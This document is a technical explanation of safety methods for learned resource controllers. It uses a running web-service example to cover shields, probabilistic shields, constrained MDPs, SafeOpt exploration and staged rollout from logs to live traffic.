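The corrections described so far are based on an action's effects over the next few minutes at most. An action can be acceptable over that period and still leave the controller unable to prevent harm later. Suppose the web service has 15 ready servers, none on order, and a load of 1,000 requests a second. The servers can carry 1,500, so no request fails. But if the load rises at its fastest, it passes 1,500 after two and a half minutes, and a server ordered immediately takes three minutes to become ready, so requests will fail whatever the controller does.

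A shield is a checker that blocks any action after which harm could no longer be reliably avoided. It relies on the safe set, which contains every state from which some allowed course of action avoids harm indefinitely, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls all other states dangerous, even if nothing has gone wrong in them yet.

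### Computing the safe set backwards

The calculation starts from the harmful states and works backwards:

1. Mark every harmful state as dangerous.
2. Look at each remaining state. If every action the controller could take there has some response from the environment that leads to a dangerous state, mark that state as dangerous too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing. The unmarked states are the safe set.

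The method treats the environment, such as web traffic, as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move, so the result does not depend on how likely any event is. From every safe state, at least one action leads to another safe state whatever the environment does, so the controller can stay in safe states forever. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states and the transitions between them.

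In the web service, a state is harmful if the load exceeds what the ready servers can carry. The opponent can add up to 200 requests a second every minute. At a load of 1,000 with nothing on order, the rounds go as follows:

| Minutes ahead | Highest load by then | Numbers of ready servers marked so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9 or fewer |
| 1 | 1,200 | 11 or fewer |
| 2 | 1,400 | 13 or fewer |
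| 3 | 1,600 | 15 or fewer |
| 4 | 1,800 | 15 or fewer |

The last round adds nothing because servers ordered now will be ready after three minutes. From then on the controller can add up to 4 servers a minute, and the load requires only 2. The load can reach 1,600 before any new server arrives, so the service needs at least 16 ready servers to be in the safe set.

Servers that are already starting also count, provided they arrive in time. Let r be the number of ready servers, a₁ the number due within one minute and a₂ the number due in the minute after that. For a load of L requests a second, the state is safe if

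r ≥ L/100 + 2

r + a₁ ≥ L/100 + 4

r + a₁ + a₂ ≥ L/100 + 6,

with each right-hand side capped at 40, because the load never exceeds 4,000. If the load is rounded up to the next hundred, there are about 34,000 combinations of load, ready servers and orders, which an ordinary computer can go through in moments.

### Which removals the shield allows

The shield tests an action by checking whether the state at the next decision will be in the safe set, even if the load rises as fast as it can before then.

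Suppose the load is 800 and 18 servers are ready, with none on order. By the next decision the load could be 1,000, which requires 16 servers. The shield therefore allows the controller to remove two servers but not three. The fixed lower bound would allow the removal of three, whether it is the 4 in the original specification or the corrected value of 8. The limit of 2 removals a minute would also block the third removal, but with 17 servers it would allow two removals and the shield only one.

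The spare-capacity rule gives the same answer: 800 ÷ 100 + 8 = 16. The rule is this calculation done by hand for one kind of action. The full shield differs from it in two ways.

A shield that looks several steps ahead can block inaction. At a load of 1,000 with 16 ready servers and none on order, the service is barely in the safe set. If the controller does nothing, then one minute later the load could be 1,200, which would need 18 servers. The shield therefore requires the controller to order at least two more. The spare-capacity rule restricts only removals, so a controller that never ordered servers would satisfy it until requests began to fail.

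A shield that looks ahead can also allow more actions than the spare-capacity rule. Suppose the load is 1,000, 18 servers are ready and 4 more are due within a minute. The controller ordered those four while the load was rising, but the rise has since stopped. The spare-capacity rule counts only ready servers, so it forbids any removal. The shield allows two removals, because the service will still have 20 ready servers at the next decision. But the shield then depends on the four new servers starting on time.

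### Shields before and after the decision

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to learned controllers. It illustrates the idea with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The computed shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would raise the level to 99, but from 94 they would raise it to 100 and fill the tank. The designers didn't have to work out this limit themselves, because it follows from the rules they wrote. The game between controller and environment used to compute the shield has 602 states.

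A shield can act before or after the controller chooses. A pre-emptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, which is masking that looks several steps ahead. With 18 ready servers and a load of 800, the list of values for n would run from 16 to 22. A post-posed shield lets the controller choose any action and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. This suits a controller that someone else has already trained, because the controller doesn't have to be changed to work with the shield. The basic construction accepts any safe replacement, so it could turn a proposal of 15 servers into 22. The designer should set it to use the nearest safe value. Alternatively, the controller can submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action.

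Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of these shields. First, if the environment behaves as the model allows, the system never breaks the safety rule and the controller always has at least one action left. Second, the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause harm with a probability above zero, whatever the controller did afterwards. They call this second property minimum interference.

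### Limits on the probability of harm

Planning for the worst case requires spare capacity. At a steady load of 1,000, the web service has to keep 18 servers when 10 would be enough. The 8 spare servers use 5,760 server-hours in a 30-day month, even if the load rises at full speed for four minutes only once a year. In some systems, no action is safe against every possible event. For instance, if any server can fail at any moment, all 18 could fail together.

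A probabilistic shield accepts a small risk. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the shield allows an action if the probability of harm within a fixed number of steps is below a threshold, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. But the controller may not do that. In their example, the limit on the probability of harm over four steps is 10%, and at each step the controller can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% risk. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because the controller could choose the harmless one from then on. It allows the risky action at each later step for the same reason. A controller that always takes the risk causes harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

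If a controller acts 1,440 times a day and each action is allowed a fresh 0.1% risk of harm, a controller that always uses the full allowance has a 76% chance of causing harm on any given day.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no redesign can remove this difficulty entirely. Ideally, a shield would keep the total probability of harm within the limit for every controller and never interfere with a controller that already meets the limit. A classical shield does both when the limit is zero, but for every limit between zero and one, there is a five-state system in which no shield can do both.

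The proof can be illustrated with a controller that runs for one day. The day is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and the probability of an outage must not exceed 50%. On either kind of day, the controller can be careful, or it can be reckless, which always causes an outage. A controller that is reckless on only one kind of day meets the limit, but one that is always reckless does not. Suppose the day is busy and the controller proposes the reckless action. The shield has no information about what the controller would have done on a quiet day. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the controller that is reckless only on busy days, which meets the limit. If it allows the action, it has to block reckless actions on quiet days to keep the always-reckless controller within the limit, and so it interferes with the controller that is reckless only on quiet days, which also meets the limit.

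A designer therefore has to choose which guarantee to weaken:

| Shield | What it guarantees about harm | What it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, for a limit of zero | Harm never happens | Only actions that could make harm unavoidable |
| Optimistic | The choices so far match those of some controller that meets the limit, but the total probability can exceed it | Nothing that a controller within the limit would do |
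| Pessimistic | The total probability stays within the limit | A choice by an acceptable controller, if an unacceptable one could have made all the same choices so far |
| Saturated | The total probability stays within the limit | Some acceptable controllers, but the shield could not allow any more without becoming unsafe |

Every row assumes that the model is exactly right and that a controller meeting the limit exists.

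The saturated shield is the most attractive when the limit matters, but there is no direct way to compute one. Heck and colleagues approach it gradually, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of choices and permit each one if the worst total probability stays within the limit. They can also update the shield using live runs, but only between runs, because they prove that updating it during a run can permit an unsafe controller.

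In one simulated power-management test, a controller tried to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. Without a shield, a controller that ignored safety had a 47.9% probability of reaching a harmful state. With the risk limit set at 5%, an older probabilistic shield allowed every action the controller proposed and left that probability unchanged. The shield built from a log reduced the probability to 5.0% and allowed 84.8% of the proposed actions. A classical shield reduced it to zero and allowed 77.1%. Accepting the 5% risk gave the controller only a little more freedom in this test, so an owner might well prefer the classical shield.

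### Models known only within ranges

The owner of the web service doesn't know the exact probability that a new server will take longer than three minutes to start. Suppose none of the last 1,000 servers took that long. The best single estimate is then zero, and a shield that used it would treat a late server as impossible. But a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.37%. If the service starts 300 servers a day, about one a day would be late at the upper end of that range.

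Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute shields from such ranges. Their calculation assumes the worst probabilities that the ranges permit. If every true probability lies within its range, any controller that obeys the shield keeps the probability of breaking the safety rule within the chosen limit. Ranges estimated from data may be wrong, so the guarantee then holds only with a certain confidence. For example, the owner could be 95% confident that the chance of an outage in a run is at most 1%. For 95% confidence that all the ranges are correct, each range has to be wider than it would be for 95% confidence in that range alone.

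They also prove, under some technical conditions, that their shield allows every controller that meets the limit under the worst probabilities in the ranges. This is consistent with the impossibility result because their shield receives more information. At each step, the controller must declare how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. In the example of busy and quiet days, it would have to commit in the morning to using the whole allowance on one kind of day or to a particular split between the two.

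Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on a media-streaming problem and two simple games, with two versions of each, using 10 to 20,000 samples of every action in every state. Their shields kept to the limit, while shields built from single estimates often broke it when the number of samples was small or moderate. The safety figures come from only 15 test runs for each trained controller, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

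The samples came from a simulator. The web service has about 34,000 states and up to seven changes in n at each, from removing two servers to adding four. Trying every change in every state 1,000 times on the live service, at one trial a minute, would take about 450 years, and many of the trials would cause outages. An owner would instead measure a few quantities, such as how long servers take to start and how fast load rises, and derive the rest from the known rules of the system.

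### A shield for prices and capacity in a GPU cloud

Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling*, simulated a cloud that rents out graphics processors (GPUs). The controller sets a price and a capacity target. Customers submit less work when the price rises. Most also submit less when delays grow, but some submit just as much however long the queue becomes. If the work from these customers alone exceeds capacity, the queue grows without end. A low price can cause this even if it looks harmless while the queue is short.

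With the settings in the simulation, the shield requires

0.3(12/P − 1) + 0.2(10/P − 1) ≤ 0.95 × 0.8 × S,

where P is the price and S the capacity. The left side is the demand from the two groups that ignore delay. Each unit of capacity completes 0.8 units of work per step, and the factor 0.95 leaves a 5% margin. For S, the shield uses the current capacity or the capacity expected after the next step, whichever is lower.

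Suppose the controller proposes a price of 4 with a capacity of 1. The demand is 0.9 and the limit is 0.76, so the shield raises the price to about 4.44 and leaves the capacity target unchanged. If the capacity is only 0.5, the limit is 0.38. Even the highest price, 6, leaves a demand of 0.43, so the shield switches to an emergency action that sets the highest price and the highest capacity target.

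The queue is guaranteed to shrink in the next step if a safe price exists and the queue is already so long that every delay-sensitive customer has left. At a capacity of 1, the guaranteed reduction is 0.04 units in a queue that can hold up to 50. There is no guarantee for shorter queues or for the emergency action.

In the simulation, a learner trained with the shield earned an average return of 339.04, compared with 30.64 without it. The shield also reduced unsafe steps to zero. Yan and colleagues counted a step as unsafe if it broke the same condition the shield enforces, so this result was nearly guaranteed. The better evidence is that the queue reached its maximum far less often during training.

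They also tested a burst in which every customer's willingness to pay tripled for 30 steps. The shielded controller raised its price and recovered, while the unshielded one let the queue grow towards its maximum. But the shield received the new demand figures as soon as the burst began, and a real platform would have to detect the change first. The simulation also left out random variation in arrivals and service, and handling that variation would require a probabilistic guarantee.

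### A shield for assigning tasks to servers

*Energy-Efficient Task Scheduling for Data Centers*, by Zhang, Ye and Strbac, simulates a data centre with tasks from a record of Alibaba's production workloads. One learned component picks the next task and another picks a server for it. The shield rules out any server without enough free processor cores or GPUs. It checks only current capacity, so it is a one-step mask. Meeting deadlines requires planning further ahead, since putting a small task on the last free GPU may leave an urgent task with nowhere to run. To account for this, the first component uses a learned estimate of future deadline violations, which comes with no guarantee.

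| Method | Energy cost above the theoretical optimum | Deadline violations (tolerance 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Both safety mechanisms | 1.07% | 0.18 |
| Neither safety mechanism | 3.85% | 1.11 |
| First in, first out | 28.65% | Within tolerance |

The comparison removes both mechanisms at once, so it cannot show how much the shield contributed. The improvement in deadlines probably came more from the learned estimate, because the shield does not consider deadlines. Zhang and colleagues do show that safety mechanisms need not raise costs. A designer who wants a true shield's guarantees for deadlines would need a model of which tasks can arrive next.

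### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only while the system behaves as the shield's model assumes. If a television advertisement makes the load rise by 300 requests a second every minute instead of 200, the web service's shield will allow unsafe states. With 16 servers ready, the load climbs from 1,000 to 1,600 after two minutes and 1,900 after three, just as the first new servers arrive. By then about 16% of requests are failing.

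The owner can get more protection by using a more pessimistic model. Planning for rises of 300 means keeping 12 spare servers after a removal instead of 8, which adds 96 server-hours a day. Planning for servers that take five minutes to start adds the same amount. No margin covers everything, and none helps if the load reading is stuck at zero.

Designers must separately decide what the shield does once reality departs from the model, and this decision is easy to overlook. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, such a departure counts as a win for the controller because the shield's guarantee doesn't cover that case, and the shield allows every action from then on. This makes sense in a proof, but it would remove the web service's protection in the middle of an unprecedented surge. It would be better for the gateway to raise an alarm, stop all removals and order servers at the fastest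 permitted rate. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software with a sensible default for dangerous states, which is to allow only the lowest-risk actions.

Their software connects shield computation to the standard tools for training learned controllers. Pranger and Könighofer say that the user's main remaining task is writing the model, which can take considerable effort and expertise. The user must also supply a function that converts live readings into model states. An error in that function, such as rounding the load down instead of up, would make the shield unreliable even if the model were perfect.

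### The number of states

Computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but each added quantity multiplies that size. Including the number of connections per server, c, increases the web service's model from about 34,000 states to about 710,000. Three services like the original, modelled together because they share a database, would have about 39 trillion states. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle billions of states.

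The usual remedy is to leave out of the model whatever does not affect safety. The shield that prevents running out of servers doesn't need the response time or the price of electricity. It doesn't need c either, as long as the gateway can always lower c to make room for more servers. Modelling the three services separately would also take much less computation, but actions that are safe for each service may not be safe for the database they share.

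Uncertain readings make the problem worse. If a reading is compatible with several states, the shield should allow only actions that are safe in all of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that a shield prepared for every possible set of states grows exponentially. The web service's 41 load levels would produce about 2.2 trillion sets. The paper suggests computing answers only for the sets that actually occur. For load, it is even simpler to check only the highest level in the set, because that level is always the most dangerous.

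### Blocked learning and reliance on the shield

Oh (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a shield need not leave a learner with a worse policy, even though the learner cannot discover the value of actions it may never try. If the shield is permissive enough, the best policy found under it earns as much in the long run as the best safe policy. In simulated tests, the shielded learners broke no limits and did at least as well as unshielded ones.

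An experiment by Könighofer and colleagues shows why the condition about permissiveness matters. A simulated drone had to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. Shields that accepted a risk of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps led to faster learning and a higher reward than having no shield. A shield that accepted no risk forced the drone to take a longer route, and its final reward was lower. An overcautious shield can reduce the reward, but the remedy is a more accurate model or a considered decision to accept some risk, because removing the shield during training would mean learning from real outages.

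Reliance on the shield is harder to prevent. When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe proposal, the designer can either penalize the proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that unsafe proposals may remain in the final policy either way. The second option does not train the learner to avoid them. The web service's controller might learn to propose 8 servers every evening, because the shield always replaces this with the smallest safe number. This works while the shield is on, but if someone switches it off for maintenance, the next proposal takes effect unchanged. A pre-emptive shield does not solve the problem, because the controller has never tried the actions that the shield withheld.

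*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* mentions discarding the shield once the learner has found an optimal policy. This is rarely wise for a live resource controller, because nobody can be sure the policy is optimal, and retraining may change it. Oh's result also applies only to a policy that runs through the same filter it trained with. The shield should therefore stay in the gateway permanently.

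## Letting the controller learn without leaving safe settings

A learning controller must be trained, usually makes some mistakes while learning, and must be retested whenever it changes. The owner of the web service should therefore first check whether a well-tuned fixed rule is good enough.

### Learners against a well-set rule

In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built RLScale-Bench, a benchmark that simulates a Kubernetes service with 1 to 10 copies. They compared six learning methods with a random controller and the usual Kubernetes formula, set to a target of 70% processor use. They tested each of the eight controllers on six load patterns with five random seeds per pattern, for 240 runs in total. Each run lasted one simulated hour, with a decision every 15 seconds. The learning methods had been trained on only one of the patterns, a load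 that varied as a random walk.

The rule cost less on all six patterns than every learner that kept violations of the service's targets reasonably low. The table shows the rule and three of the learners (PPO, SAC and DDPG).

| Controller | Cost compared with the rule, steady load | Cost compared with the rule, bursts | Violations, bursts | Violations, one sudden spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | – | – | 30.0 | 15.0 |
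| PPO | 41% more | 24% more | 13.7 | 19.1 |
| SAC | 64% more | 48% more | 8.1 | 18.9 |
| DDPG | 50% less | 56% less | 125.0 | 300.0 |

DDPG kept resource use low by running a single copy whatever the load, even though its reward penalized one violation as much as running 100 copies for a step. DDPG produces a continuous number, which the software sorted into five ranges, from "remove two copies" to "add two". A small change within a range didn't affect the reward, so training had little information about how to adjust the number, as with clamped proposals. Zhang and colleagues add that the training may also have been too short.

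Learning helped most with bursts, where PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule. The paper's abstract also reports that the best learners had an advantage on sudden spikes, but in its results the rule had fewer violations there than any learner. The counts are useful only for comparison, because some are higher than the number of steps in a run.

The benchmark also tried the rule at only one target. Lowering the target from 70% to 56% would keep about a quarter more copies running. That would cost roughly as much as PPO did on bursts and might prevent as many violations, so it is worth trying before training a controller.

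In the web service, the owner can derive a rule for the number of servers, n, directly from the load and the start-up time. The best number of connections per server, c, is harder to work out in advance because it depends on how the database behaves under many simultaneous queries. The owner could use the rule to set n and let the controller learn only c.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

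A Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning: the states, actions and reward, plus the probability of each next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on the average total cost. The controller should

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d,

where rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost and d is the limit. The cost might be 1 for every minute in which responses are too slow and 0 otherwise.

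Many learning methods cannot handle a constraint directly, so designers turn it into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier. Write R for the expected total reward and C for the expected total cost. The controller then maximises

R − λ(C − d),

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the software adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

The penalty weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, at a speed set by η. The designer only has to state the limit instead of guessing the right weight.

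Suppose the owner of the web service allows an average of 10 slow minutes a day, and η is 0.05. At a penalty of λ, a fully adapted controller causes 50 − 10λ slow minutes a day, or none if this is negative. The right penalty is therefore 4. But the controller takes a day to adapt, so each day's slow minutes depend on the previous day's penalty.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
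| Price | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Slow minutes | 50 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 |

The price is at the right level on day 3, but it keeps rising because there are still 30 slow minutes that day. On days 5 and 6, the service pays for more spare capacity than it needs. The price then drops too far, and by day 9 the service is over its limit again. Over the nine days, the service averages 18.6 slow minutes a day, nearly twice the limit.

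Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this update is integral control, the running total of errors that causes windup in classical controllers. They added one term for the current excess and another for how fast the excess is changing, which reduced the swings in simulated robot tasks. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. Research on the problem continues, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a further correction, tested only in simulation.

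### A good average with a terrible day

Suppose the limit is an average of one minute of outage a day. One controller is down for a minute every day. Another has no outages for 364 days and is then down for 365 minutes, just over six hours. Both meet the limit, but many customers would tolerate the daily minute and leave after the six-hour outage. If the second controller saves money all year by keeping too few spare servers for a rare surge, it may also earn more reward.

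Discounting can also hide a severe breach. If γ is 0.99 per minute, an outage five hours away counts for only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) as much as an outage now. A designer who uses this form of constraint should calculate how many actual minutes of outage it permits.

The results in *Saute RL* show the same pattern in a simulated car task. Without any constraint, the average safety cost per run was 19.9, and the worst 1% of runs had costs of at least 68. The price update by Stooke and colleagues lowered the average to 13.7, but the worst 1% had costs of at least 83. A method designed to limit bad runs lowered the average to 1.02 and had no cost in nine out of ten runs, but its worst 1% still had costs of at least 39. The method proposed in *Saute RL* includes safety in the state the controller uses to choose actions. Its average was 0.22, and at least 99% of its runs had no cost.

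### Violations during training

The constraint applies to the controller that training should eventually produce and doesn't limit the actions the controller tries during training. In the example of slow minutes, the penalty starts at zero and rises only after the service has broken the limit. The controller causes further violations as it explores.

In a simulation of servers that had to respond within 50 milliseconds, two common constrained learning methods each made more than 60,000 unsafe trials before they settled (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026, *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*). At one action a minute, that would be about six weeks of slow responses. A shield can block such actions during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) does this with a trusted backup controller,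 but somebody has to supply that controller and prove that it is safe.

### Exploring outwards from a known safe setting

Without a model of the system, the controller can start from a setting known to work and move away from it gradually. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for doing this, called SafeOpt, and gives a proof of when it is safe.

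Let f(x) be the average performance at setting x, and h the lowest acceptable performance. Nobody knows f, and every trial gives only a noisy measurement of it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to perform similarly, turns the measurements into an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting. The confidence interval runs from

μ(x) − bσ(x) to μ(x) + bσ(x),

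where a larger b is more cautious. SafeOpt keeps only the overlap of all the intervals it has calculated for a setting, so they never widen. Call the lower end ℓ(x). A new setting x′ joins the safe region if some setting x already in the region satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h,

where L is the most that f can change when the setting changes by one unit. Even if performance at x is as low as the interval allows, and gets worse as fast as it possibly can on the way to x′, it will still be acceptable there.

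In each round, SafeOpt looks at the safe settings that might be the best or whose measurement might enlarge the region, and tries the one with the widest interval. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler version that always tried the safe setting whose interval had the highest upper end. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the region and so never reached the better settings beyond them.

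### Two rounds with connections per server

Suppose the web service runs 16 servers at a steady load of 800 requests a second. Every c from 5 to 25 stays within the database's limit of 400 connections, so the remaining risk is slow responses. Beyond some point, raising c slows responses because too many queries compete for the database's processors. Let f(c) be the percentage of requests answered within the target time, which must be at least 90%. The service has run with c = 10 for months. The owner believes that changing c by 1 never changes f by more than 2 percentage points, so L = 2.

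In the first round, SafeOpt measures c = 10 and gets an interval of 94% to 98%. A setting two steps away could be no worse than 94 − 2 × 2 = 90%, so the safe region is 8 to 12.

The most uncertain settings in the region are now 8 and 12. In the second round, SafeOpt tries 12 and gets an interval of 96% to 99%. Since 96 − 2 × 3 = 90, the region grows to cover 8 to 15. If the lower end had been 91%, the region would have stayed the same, and SafeOpt would have kept measuring inside it.

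### What the guarantee depends on

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every trial performs acceptably and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. It may never reach the best setting overall. For example, if 18 to 20 connections gave unacceptable results but 23 gave excellent ones, SafeOpt would stop before 18.

The proof assumes that the starting setting is safe, that the noise is bounded and averages to zero, and that f is smooth and the designer knows how smooth. The last assumption is the hardest to check. Suppose the queries no longer fit in the database's memory once c passes 13, so f is 97% at 12 and 13, 91% at 14 and 85% at 15. After the second round, SafeOpt would still count 15 as safe and might try it next.

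A more cautious value, L = 6, would have prevented this but slowed the learning. The first round would have added no settings, because 94 − 6 is only 88. SafeOpt would have had to repeat the measurement at 10 until the lower end reached 96% before it could try 9 or 11.

SafeOpt also assumes that a trial has no lasting effect on the system. This is reasonable for c, which the gateway can change back within a minute, but wrong for n, because new servers take time to start. Trials of n therefore need a shield.

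Most systems have several limits. To tune real robots, Berkenkamp et al. (2016) extended SafeOpt to handle several constraints. The owner of the web service could use this version to maximise the share of fast responses while also keeping the database's processor use below 80%.

### Tuning a live database

The load changes, so a setting that is safe in the morning may not be safe in the afternoon. *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with OnlineTune, which tunes a database while customers are using it. The model's inputs include features of the data and the current mix of queries, so it can learn that one configuration suits many small transactions and another suits long reports.

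OnlineTune changed 40 settings of a MySQL database every three minutes. It started from a configuration chosen by experienced administrators and counted a new configuration as safe only if the lower end of its predicted performance was above what the administrators' configuration would achieve. At first it searched within about 5% of each setting's range. It doubled this distance after a run of improvements and halved it after a run of failures. Separate expert rules removed configurations such as those that needed more memory than the machine had.

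In tests of 400 steps with changing workloads, earlier tuners chose unsafe settings 22% to 98% of the time, and several brought the database down. OnlineTune chose unsafe settings 91.0% to 99.5% less often and caused no failures. It also improved performance by 16% to 22% over the administrators' configuration.

"Unsafe" here meant any performance below that of the administrators' configuration, so a breach could be very small. In a test with a recorded workload from a real application, OnlineTune made several unsafe choices at the beginning, but performance stayed within 10% of the required level. Such breaches would be acceptable for a speed target but not for a limit that must always hold.

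One MySQL setting shows why the expert rules were needed. It caps the number of threads that may work at once, but a value of 0 means no cap. A smooth model treats 1 as almost the same as 0, although 1 allows only a single thread and nearly stops the database. Without the expert rules, OnlineTune was likely to try values like 1. Before letting a controller learn any setting, a designer should look for special values like 0 and either exclude them or treat them as a separate on-off choice.

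OnlineTune may also relax an expert rule if the model's recommendations repeatedly conflict with it and a trial turns out well. This is sensible for a rule of thumb about buffer sizes but would be dangerous for the limit on total memory, so such limits belong in the gateway, where the tuner cannot change them.

### Prediction errors close to a limit

A controller can also learn freely while a safety layer corrects its actions. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) tested this on a simulated mobile network divided into slices for video, voice and virtual-reality games. Every 100 milliseconds, the controller divided the radio capacity among the slices. The reward favoured a low average delay for each slice. The safety layer corrected any division whose predicted delay was over the limit.

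SafeSlice had up to 93% fewer violations of the limit on individual steps than the other methods tested. A learner with the same reward but no safety layer broke the limit on average delay in all four groups of tests. A learner that used a Lagrangian multiplier performed well only when conditions were similar to those in training. A multiplier learned under one traffic pattern may be wrong for another, and the service breaks its limits while the multiplier adjusts.

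SafeSlice did less well when the operator tightened the delay limit for games from 10 milliseconds to 5. Its model's predictions were typically off by 4.4 milliseconds, nearly as much as the new limit, and the safety layer left no margin for this error when it compared predictions with the limit. If the model predicted that an action would cause a delay of 4 milliseconds, the real delay could easily be 8.

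Whenever somebody tightens a limit, the owner should compare the model's typical error with the new limit. If the error is a large fraction of the limit, the safety layer needs a margin. If no action satisfies the limit with that margin, the model isn't accurate enough for the job.

### What the logs of a fixed rule leave out

The safest data to learn from is data the system has already produced, but it covers only what the old controller did. If the web service has always run with c = 10, a year of logs contains no evidence about how it behaves with 15 connections, and another year of the same data would not add any.

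If the rule varied the setting with the load, their effects cannot be separated in the logs, as with the number of servers. Suppose the rule used 10 connections at low loads and 16 at high loads, and the average response took 40 milliseconds with 10 and 70 with 16. A model that ignored the load would predict that extra connections slow the service down, even if they speed it up.

Statistical reweighting cannot fill the gap either. The usual method estimates how a new controller would have performed by giving each logged action the weight

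(probability that the new controller chooses it) ÷ (probability that the old one did).

For an action the old rule never took, this would mean dividing by zero.

Hammar and colleagues saw the effect of gaps in the logs in experiments on a test network with real 5G software. They logged the network's behavior for 168 hours, then estimated the safe settings from the logs and a diagram of which quantities affect which. Starting from those estimates, they cautiously tried new settings. In one task, the controller could give each component between 0.3 and 3 processor cores, but the logs covered only 0.6 to 1.0. The estimates were very uncertain outside that range, and the logs did little to reduce the number of unsafe trials. In another task, the logs covered the setting's whole range and made learning about ten times as efficient.

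In simulation, the method needed only about 6 unsafe trials, compared with 60,000 for the constrained methods. The comparison is not quite fair, because the constrained methods were searching for the best controller rather than the range of safe settings. A setting counted as safe if it met the requirements at least 80% of the time, which is far too loose for a limit on failed requests. When the load kept rising, the number of unsafe trials rose to about 20 and the method found a smaller safe region.

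The owner can fill the gaps by adding small random changes to the old rule. For c, the gateway could choose 9, 10 or 11 at random every hour. For n, it could add zero, one or two servers to the rule's choice. This would use one extra server on average, or 720 server-hours in a 30-day month. The gateway must still check every pair against the connection limit, and it should log the probability of each choice for later reweighting.

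### From recorded data to full traffic

A new controller should gain influence over the live service in stages, and each stage should test something the previous one could not.

| Stage | What the controller does | What must hold first |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Trains on logs | The logs include deliberate changes to every setting it will control |
| Simulator | Acts on a simulated service, through a copy of the gateway | Its model predicts weeks it was not trained on, and responds correctly when one setting changes |
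| Shadow mode | Reads live measurements and proposes actions that nobody carries out | It beats a well-set rule with several random seeds, including on surges, late servers and stuck readings |
| Small share of traffic | Controls a tenth of the service within narrow bounds | For at least a week, the gateway would have changed few of its proposals, and engineers can explain its large disagreements with the rule |
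| All traffic, then wider bounds | Controls the whole service, with one bound widened at a time | The small group did at least as well as the rest of the service over the full range of load, and switching back to the rule worked |

The simulator should include load patterns that the controller did not train on. In RLScale-Bench, the ranking of the learners changed with the load pattern, so the learner that performs best on the training load may be a poor choice for the live service. The simulator also needs to reproduce a few past incidents. If it shows no slowdown for an hour in which the real database was overloaded, good results in the simulator are little evidence that the controller will work well on the live service.

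Shadow mode tests whether the controller copes with problems in real measurements, such as missing or late readings, but it cannot show the combined effect of the controller's proposals. Suppose the controller proposes removing one server every minute while the old rule keeps 20 running. Each proposal looks harmless because it only goes from 20 servers to 19. If the gateway had carried them out, the service would have had 10 servers left after ten minutes. To see this effect, the owner can feed the logged loads into the simulator and let the actions accumulate there.

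In the next stage, the load balancer could send a tenth of the requests to a separate group of servers. At the highest load, this group handles 400 requests a second with 4 servers, and the other 36 servers handle 3,600. With 10 connections per server, the small group uses 40 connections and the rest use 360. The gateway should limit the small group to 40 connections so that a mistake in that group cannot take connections from the other servers. Both groups still share the database's processors, so the owner has to watch the response times of both.

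Testing on a small share of traffic also cannot show how the database behaves when every server uses the new settings. Going from 10 to 12 connections per server adds 6 database connections in a small group of 3 servers, but 60 across 30 servers. Exploration on all traffic should therefore start again from the old settings, even if the small group has already tried wider ones.

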